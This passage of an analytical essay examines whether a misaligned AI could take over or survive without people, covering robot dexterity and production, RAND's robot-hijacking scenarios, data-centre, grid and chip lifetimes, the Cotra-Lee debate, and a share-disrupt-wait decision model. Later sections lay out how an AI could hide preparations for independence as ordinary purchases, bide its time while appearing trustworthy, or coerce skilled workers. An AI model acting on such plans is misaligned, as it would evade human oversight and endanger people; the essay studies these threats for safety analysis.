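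A human hand has about 17,000 of the touch receptors that such work depends on, and Brooks points out that people with numbed fingertips take much longer to light a match. He accepts that learning from huge amounts of data worked for speech and images, but says that engineers had already spent decades finding good ways to capture sound and pictures. Nobody has done the equivalent for touch. He argues that better software alone can't solve the problem, because the robots lack the sensors that would produce the data.

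Those who blame the software can point to what robots can do when a person steers them. In Stanford University's Mobile ALOHA project, people guided two robot arms with simple grippers through household jobs that included cooking shrimp, so the grippers were good enough for those jobs. The robot dog and the butter robot also did better under human control than under a language model's. The company Physical Intelligence reported in late 2025 that practice and human corrections had more than doubled its robots' speed on some difficult tasks without new hands.

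The dispute is partly about different tasks. Remote control is a good way to test whether a robot is limited by its software or its hands. If a skilled operator can do the job with the robot, the software is the limit, and if the operator also fails, the hands are. For carrying, fetching and simple household work, the evidence favours the software explanation. It does little to weaken Brooks's argument about fine work, because a robot could nudge a beach ball without being able to feel a screw thread catch.

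Software may also limit a robot, through either the model that plans its actions or the model that controls its movements. Sharrock and colleagues think the movement model is the limit in today's commercial demonstrations, such as unloading a dishwasher. One company used a fairly small language model as the planner, which suggests that the task didn't need a better one. If so, a much more intelligent planner would add little until the movements improved.

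Which side is right affects how dangerous AI could be, because a software improvement can reach every robot of the same kind within days, while better hands have to be manufactured for each robot. If Brooks is right, the slow part of premise 1c would remain slow even after a large jump in AI capability. If he is wrong, robots bought for simple work could become much more capable without new parts.

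### How quickly robots could multiply

Most working robots today are industrial arms fixed to the floor. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's association, counted about 4.66 million industrial robots in operation in 2024, and factories have installed a little over half a million a year since 2021. Humanoid robots are far rarer. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 in 2025.

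A small start doesn't rule out large numbers later. Suppose manufacturers make 10,000 robots in the first year, double production every year and never retire a robot. After n years the total is

10,000 × (2ⁿ − 1)

The total number of robots made is only 1.27 million after seven years, but about 82 million after 13. The fourteenth year adds another 82 million, so the total passes 100 million during that year. Half of all the robots ever made are always less than about a year old.

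The result is very sensitive to the doubling time:

| Yearly production doubles every | Total passes 100 million in |
|---|---|
| 2 years | year 25 |
| 1 year | year 14 |
| 6 months | year 8 |
| 3 months | year 5 |

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, argues that the number of robots could double quickly once robots build the factories that make more robots. Davidson and Hadshar expect three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that, with today's physical technology and AI doing all the thinking, the robots and factories could reproduce themselves about once a year. In the third, molecular-scale machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

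Davidson and Hadshar also expect production to speed up as manufacturers gain experience. Suppose the first 10,000 robots take a year to make, and each later batch is twice as large but takes 10% less time than the one before. The total then passes 100 million after about seven and a half years. If every batch took a full year, it would pass 100 million during year fourteen. Extrapolating from a constant growth rate can therefore be badly wrong even if the rate is correct today.

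The one-year estimate is for an economy that doesn't exist yet. Nobody has a robot factory that can run, repair itself and build another factory without people. The third stage relies on molecular machines, which face all the difficulties titotal found. The flat installation figures for industrial robots show that production doesn't keep doubling just because a technology works. Customers also have to want more robots, and more complicated workplaces have to be suitable for them.

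Raw material seems unlikely to stop the growth by itself. If each robot weighs 60 kilograms, the 82 million robots of year fourteen would weigh about 5 million tonnes in total. The around 90 million motor vehicles the world already makes each year weigh more than 100 million tonnes. Precise gears, motors and sensors, and the factories that make them, are more plausible bottlenecks.

People would certainly notice production on this scale, but premise 1d also requires them to stop it in time, and they would have little reason to stop it if the robots were useful and well behaved. In this scenario, companies build the robots for their own purposes and sell them to willing customers. A misaligned AI only has to gain control of them later, rather than build an army in secret as in Lee's example.

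### Taking over robots that people already use

Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, examine this possibility for RAND. They worry less about today's specialised machines, which existing security practice could largely protect, than about future robots that combine mobility, skilled hands and enough onboard computing power to run a very capable AI model. If millions of such robots share a weakness, an attacker such as a government, a criminal group or a misaligned AI could exploit it to turn them all against their owners at about the same time.

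Their worst case is a coordinated attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, where about a million people live or work. Hijacked vehicles and robots would damage fuel supplies, disrupt a third of the country's container shipping and obstruct the emergency services. The example assumes human-level general AI and a successful hijacking, so it illustrates what could follow from a takeover of robots but is little evidence of how likely one is.

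The robots would also have to be similar enough that most of them shared the same weakness. Robots from many makers, with different software, would be harder to take over together. So would any fleet in which an AI had to learn to operate each machine separately, although Project Fetch suggests that this learning is getting faster.

Vermeer and colleagues recommend protection in three layers. Manufacturers should first design robots to fail safely, for example by moving to a place where they can wait for repair. Security rules should then make tampering and hacking harder. Laws on liability, product standards and a few outright bans would complete the system. Among the more specific measures they put forward for consideration are:

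- keeping human-level general AI out of the systems that control mobile robots, and using narrower AI there instead
- installing updates only while a robot is at rest and connected by cable to an authorised charging station
- blocking wireless signals except from authorised controllers
- limiting a robot's speed, strength and range of movement to what its job needs
- fitting robots with receivers that let people keep them away from sensitive sites or shut them down safely
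- banning civilian robots that combine weapons, general physical ability and human-level AI

Several of these measures aim to limit a robot to the abilities its job requires. A hijacked vacuum cleaner can do very little harm, even if every security measure fails. Limiting abilities is the most dependable protection on the list because it doesn't require anyone to predict how an attack would work.

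Of the possible restrictions, customers are least likely to want limits on what a humanoid robot can do. A humanoid is valuable because it can do many jobs, and the same versatility makes it useful to a hijacker. Vermeer and colleagues say that few, if any, broad restrictions have no economic cost. They also expect bans to be hard to enforce, since inspectors would have to check very large numbers of machines and some manufacturers would follow the wording of a ban but not its purpose.

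The rule about cable updates would slow an attacker who tries to reach robots over the air. It would do much less against an attacker who controls the manufacturer's own software, because the charging stations would install the harmful update as an authorised one. The faulty CrowdStrike update reached computers through a similarly approved channel. The wireless connection for human override could also let an attacker in if its security failed. Testing updates on a few robots first would help catch obvious failures, but not harmful behaviour that starts only after the test.

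Vermeer and colleagues want governments to act now, while designs and standards are still easy to change. They also warn that if robots take over repair work, there might no longer be enough trained people to restore infrastructure after an attack.

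## What an AI would need to keep running without people

People still do nearly all the physical work that keeps AI running, so premise 2a, that an AI needs its resource base, is true of every AI system today. It is less clear how long each part of that base would last without people, and how much of their work an AI would have to take over to keep running.

### Inside the data centre

An AI's software could probably run for a long time without people if the hardware kept working. A model is a large file of numbers together with the software that runs it. It doesn't wear out, and anyone with access can copy it. People restart crashed programs and fix bugs, but software already does some of this. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) lists 678 unexpected interruptions to a recurring training job at Meta that used about 32,000 GPUs,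 the chips that do most AI computing. Automatic systems handled many of them by restarting a server or taking it out of use. In a test with about 1,500 deliberate faults, a diagnostic program identified the faulty server 97.8% of the time.

Hardware caused 78% of Meta's interruptions, most often through faults in the memory attached to the GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes in a training job with 100,000 GPUs. A failure can interrupt a job without destroying a chip, so this rate doesn't mean the cluster would be useless within days. Training is also unusually fragile, because in the standard method a single failure stops every GPU in the job. Copies of a finished model don't all have to work at the same time, so a fault in one server stops only the copies that use it.

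Figures from IBM come closer to measuring lasting damage. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month at the company, and many of these failures need repair by the manufacturer. If each failure disabled one machine and none were repaired, 54% to 78% of the machines would still work after a year.

Cooling is more urgent, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and without cooling the chips would shut down within minutes. Staff treat the water, change filters and mend pumps. Cooling caused only 2 of the 678 interruptions at Meta, but Meta has people maintaining it, so the figure is very little help in estimating how long it would run without them. A reasonable guess is weeks or months where there are spare pumps, and less where the system needs a steady supply of fresh water.

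### Electricity

Large AI sites draw tens to hundreds of megawatts each, according to *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), and most depend on the public grid. In the Straight Dope column *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, Una, an engineer with long experience of power-station control rooms, estimates in detail how long the grid would last without staff. Although she was answering a reader's question about zombies, her estimate applies to anything that removes the operators within a few hours.

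| Type of power station | Likely time without staff | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 12 to 18 hours for many stations | Alarms that need an operator every one to three hours, and an interrupted flow of coal to the burners |
| Gas | 1 to 3 days | Falling pressure in the pipeline |
| Nuclear | A few days to a week | A fault that needs an operator's response |
| Hydroelectric | Days or weeks | Equipment failure |

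The grid would fail before most of its power stations would have stopped on their own, because losing a few of them can bring down the rest. Una expected scattered blackouts within 4 to 6 hours and a loss of power across most of the United States and Canada within 24. In the North American blackout of August 2003, more than 265 power stations went offline within hours, even though their operators were trying to prevent it. National Geographic estimates that fossil-fuel stations would run for 24 hours or less without a continuous supply of fuel.

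These are informal estimates, and Una's dates from when coal supplied about half of American electricity. Coal now supplies much less, and a grid with more solar panels and batteries might keep running longer in some places. Data centres also have backup diesel generators, which would power them for a few more hours or days.

Una's 24-hour figure also assumes that nobody prepared. With enough warning, operators could divide the grid into separate islands, cut off most customers and ignore the less important alarms. Coal stations typically held 45 to 60 days of fuel, enough for six months or more at reduced output, and nuclear stations could run for perhaps a year or more before refuelling. An AI that expected to lose its human staff could make similar preparations, or get its own power station beforehand. It would still need someone or something to work the controls and make repairs.

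### Networks and spare parts

Cables, switches and optical transceivers connect the chips, and technicians replace them when they fail. According to *MCCL* (2026), even if each link lasted five years on average, the first failure in a 100,000-GPU training job would probably come in less than half an hour. Five years is about 44,000 hours, so one of 100,000 links would fail roughly every 26 minutes.

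Real links can be far more reliable than that. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures from Alibaba, where 0.057% of the links between servers and their nearest switches fail each month. At that rate, more than 99% would still work after a year without repairs. The network inside a data centre would therefore probably outlast its electricity supply by years. Long-distance cables are more exposed, and people have to climb poles or dig up ducts to repair them. A model can run in one building without these cables, but directing machines elsewhere would be harder.

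Spare parts would keep a data centre running for a while. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) uses two and a half years of error records from Delta, a large research computer, to estimate that bigger systems would need 5 to 20% more capacity than their work requires to absorb GPU failures. At the failure rates IBM reported, a data centre with 10% spare capacity and no deliveries would use up that spare capacity in two to five months. After that it would have to run fewer copies of the model, or slower ones.

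### Chip factories and mines

New chips come from a concentrated industry. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that one company dominates the supply of AI chips, another dominates their manufacture, and the manufacturer's factories need components from other companies. Chipmaking also involves thousands of delicate steps that engineers keep within tolerance. If the engineers left, a factory might keep processing the chips already inside it, but only until the next fault that a machine couldn't fix, probably within hours or days.

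That estimate rests mainly on what people say about the industry, since nobody tests it by running a leading chip factory without staff. AI Impacts, a research group, notes that much of the industry's knowledge is local, that engineers pass it on through apprenticeship and experience, and that other organisations have found it hard to copy.

Mines are even further up the supply chain from data centres. Chip-making needs very pure quartz and, according to *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026), rare minerals and supply chains that run through many jurisdictions. People drill, drive, maintain the machinery and deal with unexpected ground conditions. Most mines would stop soon after their workers left, but factories could use up their stocks first, so the loss would reach data centres last.

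The resources that would fail soonest without people are easier to replace than some that would last longer. A continent's power grid could go down within a day of losing its operators, but solar panels and batteries can power a small group of computers with little upkeep. Chips already in use would keep working after a chip factory closed, but reopening the factory could be the hardest job an AI would face.

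### How quickly the chips would run out

AI Impacts gives GPUs a life of about five to seven years. Take 10 million chips with a mean life of six years. To keep their number constant, somebody has to make and install 10 million ÷ 6, or about 1.7 million, replacements a year. If nobody does, and the failure rate stays constant, the number left after t years is

N(t) = 10,000,000 × e^(−t/6)

After six years, about 37% of the chips remain. The result depends heavily on the mean life:

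| Years without new chips | Still working, mean life 6 years | Still working, mean life 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 95% |
| 6 | 37% | 74% |
| 12 | 14% | 55% |
| 30 | 0.7% | 22% |

A constant failure rate means an old chip is no more likely to fail this month than a new one. If every chip instead wore out at exactly six years, all 10 million would work until then and none afterwards. Real chips probably fall between these extremes. The longer life is included because owners often retire working chips once newer ones are cheaper to run. An AI that couldn't get new chips would have reason to keep its old ones cool, clean and lightly used.

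If an AI lost its operators without warning, its power would probably fail much sooner than its chips. Una expected most of North America to be without power by the end of the first day, when only about 4,600 of the 10 million chips would have failed.

### Two forecasts of self-sufficient AI

In January 2026, Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI as a more concrete milestone than "artificial general intelligence", which people interpret very differently. Her test is whether AI systems, with the chips, power supply, industry and robots that support them, could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely without people.

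To keep running indefinitely without people, AI systems would need more than what people left behind. At first, they might run more copies on the same chips by improving their software. Eventually they would have to mine quartz, turn it into wafers and chips, build data centers and generate more power. As materials ran short, they would also need to find substitutes, which would require new scientific research.

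The definition also depends on what people have deployed. An AI could be clever enough to run every power station and still not be self-sufficient, because people still ran the stations and there were too few robots to replace them. Cotra doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the capabilities exist.

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee, who debated her in the magazine Asterisk in 2026, put the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. His median was 50 years, and he saw a 10 or 20% chance that it would never happen.

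Neither forecast comes from a model whose inputs anyone could check. The forecasts differ partly because Cotra takes seriously a second route, in which superintelligent systems direct laboratory research and produce tiny machines, perhaps partly biological, that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it might take decades. Their remaining disagreement is about robots and the work they would have to do.

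### What Cotra and Lee disagree about

Lee doubts that robots will soon be durable enough. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repair after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. Once a prototype matches a person, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or more affordable, easily repaired robots. Cotra thinks the main weakness of today's humanoid robots is their software, and asks whether steadily doubling production would solve the problem. Lee accepts that costs fall predictably as production grows, but not that repairability improves as predictably.

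An AI could rely on fragile robots as long as each repair took little work. If every robot in a large fleet broke down once every 168 hours of running (one week), and each repair took another robot eight hours, including the time to make the part, repairs would take up about 5% of the fleet's working time. At 80 hours per repair, they would take up nearly half. Above 168 hours, the robots couldn't keep up, and the fleet would shrink even if they did nothing but repairs.

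Lee cites machines that worked well long before they were common. Six years after he watched Starship's delivery robots carry lunches around a university, the company had grown a lot, but its robots were still not everywhere. Brooks, the roboticist who doubts that today's humanoids will learn fine handwork, has likewise warned that supplying a mass market is far harder than building a version that pleases a few dozen early customers. These are good reasons to expect a delay in an ordinary market, but they are weaker if AI does most of the engineering or if the customer will pay any price for robots.

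Lee and Cotra also disagree about tacit knowledge. Lee imagines every semiconductor worker disappearing while the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of this knowledge by then, because doing so would be profitable. A sufficiently capable AI could also read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error.

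Lee and Cotra also disagree about how profitable it would be to automate chip factories further. Lee suspects that factories have already automated the routine tasks and that replacing the remaining staff would not make production much faster. Cotra expects strong pressure to automate because TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, can't expand fast enough to meet demand. If new factories are limited by expertise that is hard to write down, as Lee suggests, AI companies have a good reason to capture that expertise, though the difficulty of writing it down may stop them.

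A slow restart is especially dangerous for an AI because it has to run on the chips it already has until the factories reopen. If that took 20 years and chips lasted six years on average, fewer than 4% of the original chips would still be working by then. An AI that had learned to run the factories before the people were gone would not have to restart them before its chips failed.

An AI would also need robots for jobs outside the chip factory, such as logging, replacing cables on poles and crawling under buildings to connect them. Lee expects specialised robots to do 95 to 99% of the work in most places, with a person nearby for the rest, because that is cheaper than building a robot for everything. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn many of these jobs at about the same time, as language models learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions from the same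 broad training. Lee's argument depends on what companies will pay for, and an AI that wanted independence might build robots for the remaining work even though no company would.

The last key question is how many people would be enough if an AI told them exactly what to do. Cotra asked whether millions of robots and only thousands of people could sustain an AI civilisation. Lee thought not, because the jobs are scattered, and a person needed at a mine in Chile has to be in Chile. Cotra guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people, but she would like someone to map the whole system and count them.

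If the number is 30 million people, automating 99% of their work would still leave 300,000, and automating 99.99% would leave 3,000. Cotra considers this range important because a few thousand people could be willing defectors or victims of coercion, which is much harder to imagine for millions.

Lee and Cotra agree more about what would change their minds. Both would watch the number, abilities and cost of humanoid robots. Lee considers humanoids the crucial sign, because rapid progress in specialised robots alone would suggest that people were still essential. Cotra would also count as evidence specialised machines that took over more of the steps in making chips and power.

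### The least developed technologies

The closest thing to an inventory of what an AI would need is *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (2024) by Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo. It lists 21 technologies that would let AI maintain itself in the physical world. Seven concern hardware, including self-repair, spare parts and self-replication. Three concern energy and materials, two concern sensing and recognition, four concern learning, and five concern communication and ethics.

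In five runs, Yamakawa asked versions of ChatGPT and Gemini to rate the difficulty of each technology from 1 (solvable within a few years) to 5 (may take more than a century). The models rated each one for AI systems with humans on hand, with remote human support, and with no support, either on Earth or in space.

In four of the five runs, difficulty was higher the less human support the AI had. Self-replication, obtaining resources and developing ethics were rated the hardest. For AI on Earth without human help, the estimates in two of these runs were a century or more for many of the technologies. In the other two, they were several decades to a century for everything except self-replication and ethics. The fifth run had the reverse order, with independence in space as the easiest case.

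Yamakawa concludes that full independence without human support would probably take more than 100 years at the current level of technology, mainly because of hardware, but warns against relying heavily on the models' predictions. That warning is justified, because the models were summarising common opinion and two runs of the same model family gave opposite answers. Some of the ratings are also irrelevant here, since an AI doesn't need to master human ethics to keep a generator running.

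The order of difficulty is more useful than the dates. Fault detection is already largely automatic in Meta's clusters, and Yamakawa expects research on learning to speed up because it doesn't have to wait for physical processes. Self-replication is hard because it combines nearly everything else, including chip factories, materials and repair. In another paper from the same year, Yamakawa expects self-sustaining digital life within several decades to a few hundred years, a range that includes Lee's median but not Cotra's.

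### Rebuilding from scavenged parts

An AI might keep running without a working economy if what people left behind lasted long enough for it to build a new one. Commenters debated this under Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1*, a 2025 post about a small team whose AI goes very quickly from unimpressive to superintelligent. In Byrnes's scenario, the AI needs very little computing power.

One commenter objected that the AI's robots, chips and solar panels would stop working within weeks or months without modern industry. The reply was a thought experiment in which everyone on Earth suddenly dies, leaving an AI as intelligent as the mathematician John von Neumann on one chip, with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots find another chip and panel, and a second copy of the AI starts work. They build a third robot from scrap, and the process continues.

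The argument is that solar panels can work for 30 years and well-kept GPUs may last for decades. Homes and data centres contain hundreds of millions of GPUs. Cheap robots without fingers can already cook a meal under remote control. The AI would eventually have to make chips, but it could use simpler methods than today's industry, which minimises cost rather than complexity. For example, it could draw circuits with electron beams, which is far too slow for a commercial factory but uses machines that are much easier to build. An AI with decades to spare could fill warehouses with these machines.

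The critic replied that the power grid would collapse within days, but the AI in the example doesn't use the grid. Many home solar systems switch off in a blackout, though a skilled electrician could get around that. The critic then conceded that an AI with its own solar power could rebuild supply chains "painfully and slowly".

That concession depends on how much computing the AI needs. If one chip can run one human-level mind, 10 million scavenged chips give the AI a workforce of 10 million. If controlling each robot takes 10,000 chips, as a pessimist might assume, the same stock controls only 1,000 robots, and about 370 after six years. Power also becomes a problem. A leading AI chip draws about 700 watts, while a 400-watt solar panel averages perhaps 70 watts over day and night. Each chip needs about ten panels and some batteries, so a robot that takes 10,000 chips to control needs about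 100,000 panels.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* notes that AI's physical dependence would shrink if capable systems needed fewer resources. Efficiency improvements that make AI cheaper for its users would therefore also make it easier for an AI to keep running without people.

Repair is the other large assumption. Another commenter suspected that each robot built from scrap would be less precise and less reliable than the one that built it. Even a moderate loss in each generation would eventually cause the population to die out. If the first robots each build two successors before they break down, and every later generation manages 20% fewer, the average number of successors per robot falls from 2 to 1.6, 1.28, 1.02 and then 0.82. The population grows to about four times its original size, so two robots become about eight, and then it shrinks. The AI might avoid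 this by finding precision tools in abandoned workshops or learning from its mistakes, and starting with thousands of robots would make early failures less serious.

The thought experiment also assumes that every human is gone. RAND's researchers thought that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, and even a few survivors could smash solar panels and robots. Without people, an AI would have to learn trades it had never practised. AI Impacts argues that it could be confident of recreating its supply chain only if it tested the necessary skills beforehand, when people would be much more likely to notice. If it waited until they were gone, each failed attempt would use up some of its remaining time and equipment.

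The scavenging argument refutes the claim that any AI would stop running if the power grid failed. But it gives no good estimate of the chance that an AI would rebuild, because nobody has built a group of robots that can make equally good copies of themselves from scrap. It also applies poorly to an AI that needs a large data centre to run.

An AI could reduce the risk by building its own infrastructure before it lost the people it depends on. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes an AI that takes control of one country through human puppets and then has robots build more robots there. The essay identifies chip factories as the main difficulty and suggests the work might take around a year. That seems very optimistic, given that the infrastructure would have to grow to roughly the size of the world economy. The essay also notes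 that hiding the infrastructure could be difficult. Until it was finished, the AI would still need people to run the factories and power stations that its robots could not.

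## When damaging shared infrastructure defeats an AI's own purpose

An AI that can't yet run its own power stations and chip factories would harm itself by killing the people who do. Claim two is that it would therefore leave those people and their infrastructure alone. How well this follows depends on the AI's other options, some of which would harm people without damaging anything the AI needs.

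### Killing everyone could also kill the AI

AI Impacts makes the case for restraint in a post called *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, where TAI stands for transformative AI. The post responds to Yudkowsky, who wrote in *AGI Ruin* that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts answers that this would show only that people had lost. Both sides can lose a war, and an AI that killed everyone tomorrow would soon lose its electricity and eventually its chips. The argument has three steps:

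1. An AI needs people to maintain its resource base.
2. It can't be sure that it could do their work until it has done it.
3. A full test would be much easier for people to detect than a lie about the AI's goals.

If an AI kills everyone without first testing the skills it would need to survive without people, it risks its whole future on skills it has never used, but running that test first would give people a warning.

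Better robots would not remove the need for a test. AI Impacts points out that most people have hands that could do any manual job, but they still have to learn each one. It also warns people against asking for the test themselves. An AI that showed it could reproduce without help by designing a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from whatever it finds, would then have the design.

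An AI might instead force or persuade skilled workers to serve it until it had learned their trades. AI Impacts accepts this possibility but thinks it would be much harder than winning over a small, chosen group, because the workers are spread across the world. One reader of the post thought the AI might manage with a fraction of today's population, perhaps controlled through implants, and that its easiest route to independence would involve keeping some people around for generations. If so, the argument gives an AI a reason not to exterminate people, but no reason not to take over, because it could keep the chip factories open by enslaving the people who run them.

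An AI might be able to kill most people long before it could replace them, because releasing a pathogen takes far fewer skills than running a chip industry. RAND's researchers found a designed pandemic to be a plausible extinction threat. Another reader objected that an AI able to kill everyone in an instant would already be able to support itself, and would hardly overlook the need to. This objection assumes that an AI would gain both abilities at the same time.

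AI Impacts also considers an AI that doesn't care whether it survives. The AI Impacts argument applies only to AI systems with long-term goals, which they can't pursue after they stop running. An AI without such goals has no reason to protect its resource base, but it also has less reason to seize everyone else's resources. AI Impacts doesn't treat this as a complete answer, since some people kill others and then themselves.

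### Partial remedies

In a comment on the AI Impacts post, Steven Byrnes agreed that a power-seeking AI would need people for more than zero days, and found the question of how many interesting. He complained that the post didn't help answer it, because it left out the AI's perspective and so omitted obvious partial remedies. He suggested imagining a person with as much influence as people might realistically give an AI in the next decade or two, such as the chief financial officer of a medium-sized technology company, and asking what that person could do to make it easier for an AI to keep running without people.

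Byrnes left the question open, but some answers are easy to list. A chief financial officer can order three years of spare parts instead of one, lease a building next to a power station, buy solar panels and batteries, replace a maintenance contractor with robots, and pay engineers to write down what they know. None of these steps makes an AI self-sufficient, but each extends the time it could last or reduces the work it would have to learn.

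These steps also make the test harder to recognise. Anyone can see the purchases, but a board of directors would take them for preparations for blackouts and staff shortages. One company might automate a warehouse and another a substation, so nobody would run the complete test that AI Impacts expects people to notice. Premise 1d therefore requires people to understand what they are seeing.

An AI wouldn't need everything in place at the start. It could do without a chip factory until its chips wore out, provided it had power for them and was confident of having a factory by then. Byrnes is therefore right that the post makes the first few years look harder than they need to be. His remedies help much less with chip factories, since a stockpile delays the need to make chips but doesn't help the AI learn how to make them.

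### Keeping the existing economy intact

apxhard, in *Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, goes further than AI Impacts and argues that even an AI that cares only about making paperclips would help humanity to thrive. Such an AI can make no more paperclips once it stops running, so its first priority is to avoid damaging itself, and to do that it has to know what it consists of.

A list of everything an AI depends on would include data centres, the power stations and factories that supply them, and those facilities' own suppliers. It would eventually include a cobalt mine in the Congo and the people who guard it, and apxhard argues that no AI could ever finish it. Any large change might therefore break a dependency that the AI doesn't know about.

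The AI knows that the present arrangement keeps it running, but it can't test a plan to replace the whole arrangement with robots in one step, so apxhard considers such a plan insane from the AI's point of view. Conflict with people is similarly risky because they are hard to predict. apxhard concludes that the safest course is to keep people happy and prosperous and to discourage them from fighting wars that might destroy the semiconductor industry.

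This is a good argument against replacing everything at once, but a poor one against replacing things gradually. An AI could replace a mine's trucks, keep the old ones until the new ones had worked for a year, and then start on the drills. If the new equipment failed, it could go back to the old equipment. apxhard recommends small steps over large changes, but a series of small steps can still replace everyone who works in the mine.

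Leaving people in charge isn't safe for the AI either. They can switch it off, stop paying for it or build a rival. apxhard treats people's unpredictability as a reason not to provoke them, but an AI would have to compare the risk of provoking them with the risk of leaving them free to act. Workers also don't have to be happy to be useful, as the history of slavery shows.

One reader of the essay had a different worry, that such an AI would discourage people from trying anything it had no data on. If the AI counts the grid and the mines as part of itself, it has a reason to stop people from changing them. It would treat a vote to close a mine or ration electricity as an injury. Such an AI could keep the economy intact while leaving people very little say over it.

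### Sharing, disrupting or waiting

A simple model makes it easier to see what these arguments depend on. Suppose that an AI runs on infrastructure it shares with people. It can continue to share, disrupt the infrastructure now in an attempt to gain control, or wait until it is self-sufficient, in the sense that Cotra and Lee debated, and make the attempt then. Let

- W be the value to the AI of unopposed control
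- S be the value to it of continued shared use
- p be the chance that sharing succeeds
- q be the chance that disruption now succeeds, which requires the AI to survive the damage
- r be the chance that waiting succeeds.

If failure is worth nothing, the expected values are pS for sharing, qW for disrupting and rW for waiting. Take W = 100, S = 10, p = 0.9, q = 0.1 and r = 0.4. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them. The table shows what happens when one or two of them change:

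| Case | Share | Disrupt now | Wait | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No option to wait | 9 | 10 | – | Disrupt |
| Original numbers | 9 | 10 | 40 | Wait |
| Waiting rarely succeeds (r = 0.05) | 9 | 10 | 5 | Disrupt |
| Neither route to control is likely (q = r = 0.05) | 9 | 5 | 5 | Share |
| Sharing is worth more (S = 50) | 45 | 10 | 40 | Share |

The AI in this example depends heavily on people. Suppose it has a 50% chance of defeating them and, if it does, only a 20% chance of keeping itself running afterwards. Its overall chance of success is then q = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. If the AI can't wait, disruption still narrowly beats sharing, because control is worth ten times as much as sharing.

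In general, disruption beats sharing when q is greater than pS/W, which is 0.09 here. Total dependence on the infrastructure guarantees restraint because q is then zero, but if the dependence is only partial, a large enough W can still make disruption the better choice.

The argument depends mostly on the AI's option to wait. Waiting and disruption lead to the same prize, so W cancels out of the comparison, and waiting is better whenever r is greater than q. An AI that wants control very badly therefore has just as much reason to be patient as one that wants it only a little more than sharing. This is the best argument for claim two, but it supports only a delay. It may also fail if the AI expects people to replace it or shut it down before it becomes independent, because r could then fall below q.

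Disagreements about restraint can be understood as disagreements about these quantities. AI Impacts argues that q is small for an AI that hasn't tested its skills. Byrnes's remedies raise both q and r. With the original p, S and W, apxhard's conclusion holds only if q and r are both below 0.09. The essay gives reasons to think that an abrupt, untested replacement would fail that often, but not that a careful, gradual one would.

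How much W exceeds S is a separate dispute. An AI that wants to prove one theorem might gain very little from controlling the world, while one that wants as many paperclips as possible might gain a great deal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that power can be useful for many goals without agents pursuing it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and concludes that the leading arguments don't establish that they would. If W is only slightly larger than S, sharing is the best choice across a wide range of chances.

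The model also assumes that the AI compares its options sensibly. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* similarly describes takeover attempts as rational choices. It assumes that the AI must see a realistic chance of success before it makes an attempt, and that its view is reasonably accurate. An AI that badly overestimated q could disrupt its own resource base when it should wait.

Another simplification is that the chances stay the same whatever people do. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models both sides' choices. The AI cooperates or fights, and people trust it or try to shut it down first. If the AI would lose by fighting, people's best choice is to trust it. If it would gain or break even, people expect betrayal, and the only stable outcome is that they try to shut it down and it fights.

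It is very hard for people to decide whether to trust an AI that would lose by fighting them today but gain by fighting later. Today's incentives favour trusting it, and while it waits, it pays its bills and keeps the grid running exactly as a permanently peaceful AI would. Years of good behaviour are therefore weak evidence about which kind of AI people have. A better sign would be a change in what the AI could do without them, such as a sealed data centre whose machines carry out all their own repairs.

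### When more resources are worth taking

Arguments that an AI would seek resources often rely on the idea that extra options can't hurt. Sienicki and Sienicki state the conditions under which this is true. Let A be the set of plans an AI can carry out now and B a larger set that includes all of A. If the old plans remain available, cost no more and are worth as much as before, then

best value in B ≥ best value in A

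New plans can't lower the best value the AI can attain, because it can always ignore them. In the model above, adding the option to wait raises that value from 10 to 40 and makes immediate disruption less attractive. Adding a fourth option worth 3 would leave the value at 40, so an extra option isn't always useful.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) relates this kind of result to I. J. Good's theorem that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility. The paper's formal results somewhat support the claim that AI systems would seek money, energy and computing power, but it acknowledges that treating these as useful for any goal takes quite a bit of idealisation.

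An AI has to use resources to take more by force. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) represents part of this expenditure as a cost function. In this model, an AI can take everything held by less powerful agents, but it first has to use resources to become more powerful, and each further increase in power requires at least as many resources as the one before. A newly started paperclip-making AI has no special talent for taking resources or defending its own, so it would have to learn both, using resources it could have used to make paperclips.

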